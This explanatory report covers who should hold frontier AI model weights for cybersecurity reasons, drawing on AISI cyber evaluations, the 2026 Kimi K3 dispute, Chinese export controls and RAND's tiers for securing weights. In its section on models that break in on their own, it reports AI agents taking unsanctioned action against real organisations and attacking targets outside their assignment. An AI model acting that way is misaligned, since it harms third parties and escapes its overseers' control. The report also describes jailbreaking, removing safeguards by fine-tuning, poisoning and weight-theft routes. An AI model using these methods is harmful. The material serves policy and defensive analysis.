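# Giving up ownership of advanced AI models for the sake of cybersecurity: who holds the models, what it protects and what it costs

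## What it means to own an AI model, and which threats restriction is meant to stop

The most capable AI models can find flaws in software and write programs that exploit them, which is useful both to people who repair computer systems and to people who break into them. In 2026, developers and governments began to limit who may hold or use such models, hoping to keep this ability from attackers. Some developers do not publish their models, or allow only customers they have approved to use them. Governments have claimed some control over releases, and some proposals would have a state own a model or the company that made it. Each of these limits takes away part of someone's ownership, and the security it provides is often hard to measure.

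The models at issue are mostly frontier models, which are among the most capable that exist at a given time. A model stops being a frontier model when better ones appear, even though its abilities stay the same.

### Weights, copies and requests

An AI model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights, which developers set through a long and expensive training process. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that the weights determine how much importance the model gives to each part of its input, and so how it behaves. After training, anyone with a copy of the file and enough computers can run the model without the developer's help.

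Anyone may download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. The term covers less than "open source", because developers who publish weights often keep back the training data and code that users would need to rebuild the model from scratch. The weights of a closed model stay on the machines of its developer or a host, typically a cloud company. Customers send requests over the internet and receive answers.

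This matters most after release. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a developer can do while it hosts a model: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect unusual activity, cut off a customer, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, or withdraw the model. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that make a model refuse or block dangerous requests. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that the company rates as higher risk.

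Once someone downloads a model, the developer loses these controls over that copy. The holder can duplicate the file, move it to a machine with no internet connection and pass it on. The developer cannot reach any of the copies, and deleting the original does not affect them. The file does not include the filters that ran on the host's machines. It keeps the refusals that training built into the weights, but further training can remove them. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues did this to Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. Licences are a weak substitute for technical control. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues note that its models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes.

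Even when a model is hosted, users can sometimes jailbreak it, which means getting it to answer requests that its safeguards should block. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still failed to refuse about one in twelve. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests models, often before their launch. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, AISI had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested by December 2025, though the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had grown from minutes to several hours. The host of a closed model can at least notice such an attack and respond to it.

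Honest users also benefit from having their own copy of a model. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that, according to AISI, the benefits of open weights include being able to keep data private, adapt the model, save money and build on a model that no provider can alter or switch off.

### Six powers and five arrangements

Ownership of a model can be divided into at least six powers: holding the weights, running them, modifying them, choosing the users, setting the safeguards and earning the income. Different arrangements give these powers to different parties.

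An ordinary closed service admits nearly anyone who pays and accepts the terms. Under restricted access, only chosen organisations or people may use a closed model or its full capabilities. In Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for example, the developer picks the participants. Verified access is a form of restricted access in which users qualify by proving who they are and what work they do. A government veto lets a state stop a developer from supplying a model that the developer still owns. With a government-held model, a state controls the weights and their use by owning the developer or the project.

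| Power | Open weights | Ordinary closed service | Restricted access | Government veto | Government-held model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the weights | Anyone who downloads them | Developer and its hosts | Developer and its hosts | Developer and its hosts | The state, or a company under its control |
| Run them | Anyone with enough computers | Developer and hosts, at customers' request | Developer and hosts, at the request of chosen customers | Developer for itself; for others only while the state allows it | The state and those it authorises |
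| Modify them | Anyone with a copy | Developer; customers only through tuning services it offers | Developer; customers only as it permits | Developer | The state |
| Choose the users | Nobody, after release | Developer, under general terms | Developer, case by case or by verification | Developer, within what the state permits | The state |
| Set the safeguards | Whoever runs the copy | Developer | Developer, often with looser settings for approved users | Developer; the state can make changes a condition of consent | The state |
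| Earn the income | Anyone who builds a service on the model | Developer and hosts | Developer and hosts, from fewer customers | Developer and hosts, but nothing from customers the state shuts out | Depends on the terms of state control |

"Giving up ownership" means something different for each party. For a user, it usually means renting a model they could otherwise have owned. A security firm that rents a model must show its requests to the provider, cannot retrain the model freely, and may find that the model refuses work it did the day before. Users keep any copies they have already downloaded but lose the chance to hold the next, stronger model.

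A developer that declines to publish its weights keeps all six powers of ownership. It starts to give up ownership when it turns customers away, gives up more when a government can forbid sales, and loses it entirely if the state takes the weights.

States seldom own frontier models. A state that leaves the weights in private hands gives up independence, because its ministries and testers need a company's permission to use or examine the model. A foreign state may also need the consent of the developer's home government. Stuart Harvey, who runs the software company Datactic, argued in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that the UK should not need developers' permission to look inside their models and should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country.

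### Attackers who use a model

Restriction is most often meant to stop attackers who use a capable model as a tool. How serious this threat is depends on what the models can do, and the public evidence about that changed quickly in 2026.

AISI has tracked AI cyber capabilities since 2023, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In late 2025 models completed about half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from under 10% two years earlier. AISI also estimates a time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model can complete at a fixed success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and in May Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude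 Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had gone well above even that trend. Both models solved nearly all of the longest tasks in the set, which left little room to measure better performance.

Single tasks are a limited test of whether a model can carry out a real intrusion, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must chain many steps. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. By May it had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

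The institute's newest result, in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), comes from a much harder simulated network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its corporate, management and research systems are separate, and automated protection runs on its machines. The models began without login credentials and were told only to recover the scrambled password of the research domain's administrator. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), successful runs cost a median of $168 and took a median of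 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had spent five months on the simulation and, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports, had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

The result is not a reliable forecast of what would happen to a real company. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and one of the standard Windows protections for passwords was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's configuration also let the models reach internal services directly, so the test shows what they can do once inside a network but provides much less evidence about whether they can get in. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's authority on computer security, cautioned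 in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He still thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks on their own. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports. This is compatible with Haigh's caution, because AISI was describing the models' skill and Haigh was describing the networks they would face.

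Attacks outside the laboratory were also rising. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro. The number of reports cannot show which models the attackers used, or whether restricting those models would have stopped the attacks.

According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI responded to the Zero Energy result by saying that AISI had tested a pre-release version, that the public version has stricter safeguards, and that wider access requires additional vetting. Much of the case for restriction rests on this reply. Someone with a copy of equally capable weights would not have to get past the safeguards and monitoring that a customer of the hosted model faces, and would be working under conditions close to those of AISI's test.

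The operator of a closed service can stop attackers of this kind by refusing requests and by monitoring and closing accounts, but these measures fail when a jailbreak or a false identity gets through. Restricted access limits use to fewer accounts, each tied to a name, and gives defenders time to use the model before attackers have an equivalent. A government veto can remove a model from the market, but defenders lose access too, and the veto binds only developers within that state's power. Government custody limits use to people the state authorises, but it does not protect against the state itself, which may want to break into other people's systems. Open weights do not restrict anyone, so they can improve security only through what defenders do with their own copies.

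### Thieves and copiers

An attacker who is not given access to a model's weights may try to steal them, by intrusion or with an insider's help. A successful thief can then use the model as if its weights had been openly released. Distillation is a slower way to copy a model. The copier collects a large number of the model's answers and trains another model on them, which transfers some of its ability without the weights.

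The arrangements affect these two routes differently. Restricted access hampers distillation because it reduces the number of accounts through which a copier could gather answers and makes bulk collection easier to spot. It doesn't protect the weights file, which needs guarded machines and trustworthy staff however few customers there are. A government veto also cuts off the supply of answers but leaves the weights on the developer's servers. State custody could bring the protection that governments give their own secrets, but it would make the project an obvious target for other states. If the weights are open, there is nothing left to steal.

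### Models that break in on their own

The threat of AI agents (models that use tools to act over many steps) taking unsanctioned action was largely hypothetical until 2026. On 28 July that year, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine cyber evaluation. AISI's *Incident Report* states that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The evaluation was deliberately permissive, with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also had incidents.

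AISI then examined the behaviour in full simulation, where no action could reach the outside world. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber filters off, attacked targets outside its assignment more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. Some were supply-chain attacks, which reach a victim through software or a supplier that the victim trusts. The rates may not carry over to real deployments, but the real incidents show that the behaviour also occurs outside simulation.

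Screening customers would not have prevented the incident at AISI, where authorised testers were using the models. The relevant measures are isolating the test machines, keeping filters active, and giving someone the information and authority to stop a run. The host of a closed model can have that role, but only the person running a downloaded copy can stop it. A government veto over supply would affect a developer's internal tests only if it extended to them. State custody would move the danger into the state's own laboratories, and agents also got out at AISI, which is a government body.

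### Five questions for each restriction

Every restriction of this kind raises the same questions: what security did it gain, for how long, against whom, who bore the burden, and who can contest the decision?

The security gain from restricting a model is hard to establish because prevented attacks leave no record. Flaws that defenders found and repaired while they had exclusive access to a model are fairly direct evidence. A developer's figures for refused requests are weaker evidence, since real attackers may try methods that the developer did not.

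How long a restriction helps depends on the head start, the time defenders have with a capability before attackers get an equivalent one. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber skills by four to seven months, and Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. If a restriction lasts about as long as this lag, its benefit is whatever defenders manage to repair in the meantime. That is presumably why NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) is addressed to every organisation, not only those that run AI.

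How well restriction works depends on whom it is meant to stop. Identity checks may deter a petty criminal but do little to stop an intelligence service that can steal weights or train its own model. Restriction may also harm those who pose no threat, including researchers without an approved employer, small firms, competitors of the customers chosen for access, and whole countries outside the developer's home market.

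Whether any of them can object depends on who decides. Toh and Jain compare three ways to sort models into levels of access. Developers can do it themselves, which is quick but has no independent check. Regulators can set thresholds in law, which carries more authority but is slower and less precise. Toh and Jain prefer the third option, in which an independent body certifies each model against published tests. Even then, a customer who is turned away would need an explanation and a way to appeal.

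## Open-weight models: what is lost and gained when nobody can download the frontier

The question of whether governments should limit open weights became urgent in July 2026, when a Chinese company released the weights of a model nearly as capable as the best American models. US officials discussed measures that would have amounted to a ban on such models, and three months later the Chinese government proposed its own export controls.

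### Kimi K3 and the reaction in Washington

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released the open-weight model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. According to 观察者网's *中国AI放大招后，美政府被曝要下黑手* (2026), the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Moonshot claimed that it outperformed every competitor except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. K3 uses only a small part of its network for each piece of text, which makes it cheaper to run, but the whole file still has to fit in memory. At one byte per parameter, that takes about 2.8 terabytes, far more than a personal computer has. Users therefore need a cluster of specialised machines to run K3, either their own or a hosting company's.

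Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build K3, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The White House also alleged that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the White House account, according to Stan's *White House* (2026). VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Moonshot attributed K3's improvement to changes in its architecture, not distillation.

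The administration had been considering restrictions on Chinese models since 2025. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs blocking US access to Chinese AI models* lists several options that sources described to the news site Axios. The Commerce Department could put Chinese developers on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, after which American companies would probably need a licence to use their technology. Security agencies could publish a warning about the developers. An executive order could let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department had also drafted supply-chain rules against Chinese open-weight models, but officials who feared the rules would harm innovation blocked them. According to The Decoder's summary of New York Times reporting, senior officials also discussed sanctions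 after K3 came out, as well as a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers.

The government could discourage the use of Chinese AI models without banning them. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, said warnings and soft guidelines might create "enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off", according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*.

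Much of the American technology industry objected. On 22 July, 179 startups wrote to the administration that losing access to foreign models would be "a tax on intelligence", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump under pressure from all sides*. Two days later, a much larger group of companies defended open models in a joint letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia, Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI signed it, but Anthropic did not. OpenAI signed even though the New York Times had reported that both it and Anthropic were pressing for restrictions on Chinese rivals. OpenAI told the newspaper that open and closed models both have a role, and that Chinese progress was a reason for a national framework.

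Both camps had money at stake. Chipmakers and cloud companies earn more when many organisations run their own models, while OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell access to closed ones. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the New York Times that the dispute was mostly about money and market power. These financial interests are a reason to check each side's security claims against other evidence, though they don't make the claims false.

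The administration backed off and turned to making American models more competitive. By 15 October it had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). Zhou describes a narrower approach that combines procurement bans, technical defences against distillation and support for American open models.

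A ban would have done little to stop attackers, because Moonshot had already published the weights and the proposed measures would mainly have bound people who obey American law. *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026) points out that everyone else in the world would still have had access.

The measures were better suited to a different risk, that Chinese models write insecure software for their users. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites two studies. In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a request mentioned topics politically sensitive in China. In June 2026 the consultancy Booz Allen reported that three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when testers told them the user worked for the US government. There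 is no public evidence that a state planted a hidden weakness in any of these models. A government worried about such flaws can keep the models out of its ministries and power stations without restricting anyone else.

### The case for withholding weights

The argument for keeping a capable model closed starts from the fact that anyone with a copy can cheaply remove its safeguards, as the experiment with Llama 2-Chat showed. Developers differ greatly in how well their models resist jailbreaks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, found in 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for American reference models. This resistance is valuable in a hosted model, where attackers have to rely on prompts, but much less so in a downloaded model, which they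 can retrain.

Nobody can monitor what people do with an open-weight model once they have downloaded it. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, write that open weights appeal to hackers because they can run the models locally and change the settings. They also report that in October 2026 CrowdStrike researchers said hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Investigators of such attacks have no accounts or requests to study, so they have to work backwards from the victims. CrowdStrike's finding shows that attackers use open models, but it doesn't establish that they would have failed without them.

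Release is also permanent. The companies that signed the July letter concede that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". The Manhattan Institute counts 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. If someone discovers a dangerous ability after release, the developer can publish a safer version, but attackers will keep the old one. Tests before release therefore have to anticipate what users will be able to do with a model later, with better tools and more practice.

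The strongest reason for caution is that a developer can publish a withheld model later but cannot take back a published one. When the danger is uncertain, waiting preserves both choices. But while the developer waits, everyone who would have used the model goes without it, and security improves only if attackers lack something equally good.

### Marginal risk and the lag behind closed models

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds, given what is already available to attackers. Evaluators estimate it by comparing what attackers could do with the new model to what they could do with older open models, jailbroken closed models, ordinary hacking tools and their own skill. Suppose a new open model can exploit 60% of the flaws in a test set. The release adds little risk if attackers can already download a model that exploits 55%, but a great deal if the best earlier model exploits only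 10%.

The US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration used this comparison in its 2024 report on open weights. It concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions and advised the government to keep monitoring the risks. Models have become far better at cyber tasks since then, so the conclusion is now mostly of historical interest, but the method is still useful.

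Measuring a model's risk against models already available has a serious weakness, because that baseline keeps moving. If each release is only slightly better than the last, each adds little risk, but a year of such releases can give everyone a dangerous ability. Evaluators can correct for this by also comparing each model with what was available at a fixed date, or by setting an absolute limit. They should compare benefits the same way, because a model that adds little for attackers may also add little for defenders.

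The lag between open and closed models gives a rough idea of how long withholding can help. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the lag at about four months in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026). Epoch measures how long open models take to match closed models' scores on an index that combines many benchmarks. The index covers general ability, so the lag in cyber skill could be longer or shorter.

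AISI's July 2026 estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap covers only cyber skills. AISI tested two leading Chinese open-weight models on tasks such as exploiting software flaws, breaking into web applications and reverse-engineering programs without their source code. According to the Manhattan Institute, the gap in 2025 was six to ten months.

AISI estimated in February that the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months. If that rate held, a model four to seven months behind could complete tasks about 36% to 55% as long as those the best closed models can. That gap is a real handicap for an attacker attempting a long intrusion, but it does little to protect a target whose flaws a slightly older model could find.

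How long withholding a model delays attackers depends on who withholds it. If OpenAI or Anthropic keeps a frontier model closed, the public can expect to download a similarly skilled one four to seven months later, so the decision delays access by roughly that long at most. Moonshot's K3 was already among the best open models, so keeping it private would have delayed attackers only until another open developer caught up. Neither estimate measures that delay, but it could be short, since several Chinese companies publish strong models.

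If every capable developer withheld its weights, attackers could no longer wait for open-weight models to catch up with the frontier. They would have to steal a model, train one themselves or jailbreak a hosted one. Most of the possible security benefit therefore depends on developers acting together, and any one of them could undo it by publishing its weights.

### What users lose

Privacy matters most to organisations such as hospitals, universities and governments, which often cannot send their data to an outside company. They can train a downloaded model on private records and keep the improved version. Security teams have another reason to want a downloaded model, because a hosted one may refuse to handle malicious code, as Hugging Face discovered during a break-in in July 2026.

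Open weights also let outsiders test a model without asking its developer. CAISI tested DeepSeek models it had downloaded, so the company could not choose the tests or change a model partway through. The signatories of the July letter argue that this scrutiny makes AI safer, as it did for open-source software. The comparison is limited because nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads source code to understand what a program does. Manhattan Institute cites research by Anthropic and AISI in which as few as 250 poisoned documents in the training data planted a hidden weakness in a model. Outsiders with the weights can test for such weaknesses but may never try the request that triggers one.

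Open models lower prices because any company with enough servers can offer them, and competition among these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models handled 1.2% of the text in late 2024 and nearly 30% at their peaks in 2025, according to figures the Manhattan Institute cites. By April 2026, Chinese developers' share exceeded 45%. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and probably care more about price than most, so these shares may overstate Chinese models' place in the whole market. But they do show that many developers will leave American models for cheaper ones.

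Closing the weights does not always make a model expensive. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alibaba charged $1.50 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text) when it launched the model in November 2026. Earlier Qwen flagships had open weights. Other hosts cannot undercut Alibaba on Qwen4-Max, so its customers depend on rival models to keep the price down.

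Dependence on a few suppliers also carries security risks. If most hospitals and banks use the same two or three closed models, one breach or outage can affect many of them at once, and the July letter warns of such "single points of failure". A country whose companies rent American models can also lose access if an American company or official decides to cut it off. Open weights reduce this dependence but do not end it, because companies still need the developer for the next version. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, describes Indian businesses that use DeepSeek and Alibaba models and now face uncertainty about future releases.

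Opponents of restriction also argue that it moves use to places where nobody can see it. Ball favored some pressure on companies but warned that too much would scare large cloud companies away from Chinese models and drive startups to "sketchier providers". This is a good argument against banning a model that is already public. The machines needed to run K3 are expensive, so reputable hosts are among the few places where someone might notice misuse, and a ban would push customers away from them. It is a weaker argument against a developer never publishing its weights, because nobody else would have a copy to run. Some users would turn to the best remaining open model, which in 2026 was usually Chinese.

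### Beijing's draft controls

The Chinese government had its own worries about open weights before K3. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes a non-binding framework from September 2025 in which China's most influential AI standards body addressed the abuse of open-source models.

On 16 October 2026 the ministries of commerce and of science and technology went further. They proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Under the draft, a developer would need a licence to export the weights of a large model that passes any one of three thresholds, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains:

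- The developer used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train it. The largest Chinese models had used about a fifth of that.
- It has at least two trillion parameters. Four Chinese models did, including Kimi K3.
- It ranks among the world's top ten in public evaluations. The ministries did not name a ranking, and a high place on a single measure, such as usage or safety, might be enough.

According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the size threshold applies to models trained on "important data", a legal category for information whose leak may endanger national security or public safety. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* and ChinaTalk treat the data and size tests as separate. If the newspaper is right, a developer could escape the threshold by leaving such data out of training.

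The draft would also forbid the export of AI technology that generates malicious code, evades detection and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI that helps to find vulnerabilities would need a licence. This distinction is sensible in principle but may be hard to apply, because a model that is good at finding flaws is often also good at exploiting them.

The proposal would still allow open-weight releases. In published answers reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the commerce ministry excludes technology that is already public, so K3 would stay available, and promises automatic licences for open-source AI releases. Foreign customers could still send requests to a restricted model hosted in China. Installing such a model abroad would count as an export, though a Chinese company using its own overseas cloud could get an automatic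 licence.

Colville asks whether the automatic licences will be extra paperwork or a new form of control. The early evidence points towards paperwork. Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and proceeded with open releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. That report came from an account run by China's state broadcaster, and two approvals are little evidence of how the government would treat a model that worried it. Registration gives officials advance notice of releases, which they could later use to delay or refuse one. Public consultation ended on 15 November, and five days later Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) described the scope of the rules as still unsettled.

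Chinese developers were already becoming more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba added security measures to Qwen4-Max and promised smaller versions soon, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the draft. Alibaba could expect an automatic licence for an open release, and it had a commercial reason to keep its best model closed, since open release has cost Chinese companies revenue.

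### Proposals between open and closed

Alibaba's approach, publishing weaker models and keeping the strongest closed, is one form of tiered release. Another is to publish each model after a delay. Both give users something to run on their own machines while letting defenders use the best model first. The main difficulty is deciding when a model is safe to publish. If developers always release the model one step behind the frontier, public models improve along with closed ones, and eventually the model they release will be dangerous. Any delay also has to be long enough for defenders to fix the vulnerabilities the model can find. A developer could instead withhold any model above a fixed level of cyber ability, but its open models would then fall further behind as closed models improve, and users would have more reason to choose a less cautious developer.

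A developer can also publish a capable model after removing some of its dangerous skills. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that leaving offensive cyber material out of training makes misuse harder at a reasonable cost, but cannot eliminate the risk. This protection should last longer than training a model to refuse, because an attacker must teach the model the missing skill rather than just remove its refusals. It is uncertain how much longer, because a model that writes excellent software already has much of the knowledge needed to attack software.

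Letting only vetted researchers download the weights would preserve independent inspection and some local control of data. But one careless or dishonest recipient can make a limited release public. Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within weeks someone had posted the weights online. It would be safer to let researchers run, modify and thoroughly inspect the model on machines that the developer or a public body controls, without letting them take the weights away. That would not help a hospital that wants to keep its records in the building.

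Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls work only at the right chokepoints. Once weights are public, little is left to control. China's draft would apply just before that, when a company is about to transfer the weights abroad. The United States intervenes earlier, by controlling the computing power that developers need for training.

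Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, suppliers need permission to sell advanced chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The limit is roughly the computing power of 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Zhipu, another Chinese developer of open models, had expected to release GLM-5.5 in November, but a source told Reuters that the restrictions could delay it until early 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all access to overseas computing.

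If these forecasts are right, the rule could lengthen the lag and give defenders more time than any single developer could by withholding a model. But the forecasts come from anonymous sources, and Chinese companies are working to replace the lost capacity with Huawei chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows the industry, expects it to become clear in 2027 whether Chinese systems can sustain large training runs. The rule also delays models that would help hospitals as much as those that would help hackers, so users around the world lose cheap models.

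The Manhattan Institute proposes giving American AI developers protection from antitrust law in exchange for open-weight models. Developers want Congress to grant this protection when they cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. Those that accepted it would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. Developers could then share warnings about attackers, and users could plan for new American open models.

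The plan would do more for competition than for security. It would not stop Chinese developers from publishing, and attackers could keep using whichever open model suited them best. Its main security benefit would be giving honest users an alternative to models that write insecure code or are easy to hijack. In the CAISI tests, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model, so an open model need not be easy to hijack.

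The Manhattan Institute acknowledges that the range of suitable models is narrow. They must be good enough to compete with Chinese models, safe enough to publish and of limited use to anyone who wants to copy the developer's best work. Developers could also decline the exchange if they valued their secrets more than the legal protection. Much would depend on the evaluators' standard. An American model with the same cyber skills as Kimi K3 would add little risk, but it could still fail a test that set an absolute limit on those skills.

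## Keeping closed weights closed: theft, insiders and copying

Withholding a model's weights delays attackers only as long as none of them can steal a copy, and the developer may never learn of a theft. For *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security, about what it would take to protect weights from increasingly capable attackers.

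Weights are a tempting target because stealing them saves the cost of training. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but estimated in 2024 that running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The developer's main advantage is that weights take up terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. A model's design is much smaller, and an engineer can memorise it and take it elsewhere.

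### Who might steal the weights, and how

RAND sorts attacks into five classes, from weakest to strongest, by the attackers' skill and resources. The first class is attempts by amateurs. The second is moderate efforts by professional hackers against whatever targets look easy. The third is attacks by large criminal groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees, which RAND groups together because defending against any of them takes a similar investment. The fourth is standard operations by intelligence agencies and state-backed groups, and the most capable countries can each mount more than 100 of these a year. The fifth is the handful of operations that those countries treat as top priorities.

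RAND lists 38 routes these attackers could take, most of them already used in real attacks, and groups them into nine categories. Four cover ordinary computer intrusion: running unauthorised code, using stolen credentials, defeating the access controls, and going around them, for example by finding a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure machine. The other five are attacks specific to AI systems, eavesdropping and access to isolated networks, physical entry, compromised suppliers, and the recruitment or coercion of people, such as bribing an employee or getting an accomplice hired.

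The experts estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method against an average technology company with only basic security. Probably only states could succeed with eight of the methods. A company that has prepared only for criminals may therefore have no defence against those eight. Excellent software security does not make up for this, because an attacker needs only one method that works.

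The estimates are least certain for the most serious threats. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking but differed widely about physical entry, attacks through suppliers, human spies and what states can do. Several national security experts told RAND that most of the top-priority state attacks they knew of had never become public, so RAND warns that its assessment may understate the danger.

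The assessment also predates AI models that can carry out long intrusions by themselves. AISI's Zero Energy results suggest that smaller groups may now be able to use some methods that once required a state's resources, though defenders can use the same models to find flaws first. RAND's list does not include an AI agent copying weights without a person telling it to, a possibility that is harder to dismiss after the unsanctioned attacks of 2026.

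### The five security levels

For each class of attacker, RAND describes a security level that should probably stop it. Every level includes the measures of the levels below.

| Level | Attacks it should stop | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, access controls, software updates, the standard protections of cloud companies |
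| SL2 | Most moderate efforts by professional hackers | Weights kept only on servers, encryption, a log of every sensitive interaction, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and the developer's own staff | Fewer people with access, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
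| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, encryption of the weights while in use, occasional integrity tests of staff, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, rigorous inspection of devices, protection equivalent to that of top-secret intelligence, eight independent layers |

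SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. Protection against them begins at SL3, mainly through software that lets staff send requests to a model but not copy its weights. This also helps against outsiders, because a hacker who takes over an employee's computer can do only what the employee was allowed to do.

The limit on outgoing data at SL4 relies on the weights being large. A file of 2.8 terabytes, about the size of Kimi K3, would take about 32 days to leave through a connection limited to one megabyte per second. Text answers are much smaller, so the limit might still leave enough capacity for customers. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure, which some considered extremely useful and nearly free, while others thought it would not work and severely harm legitimate use.

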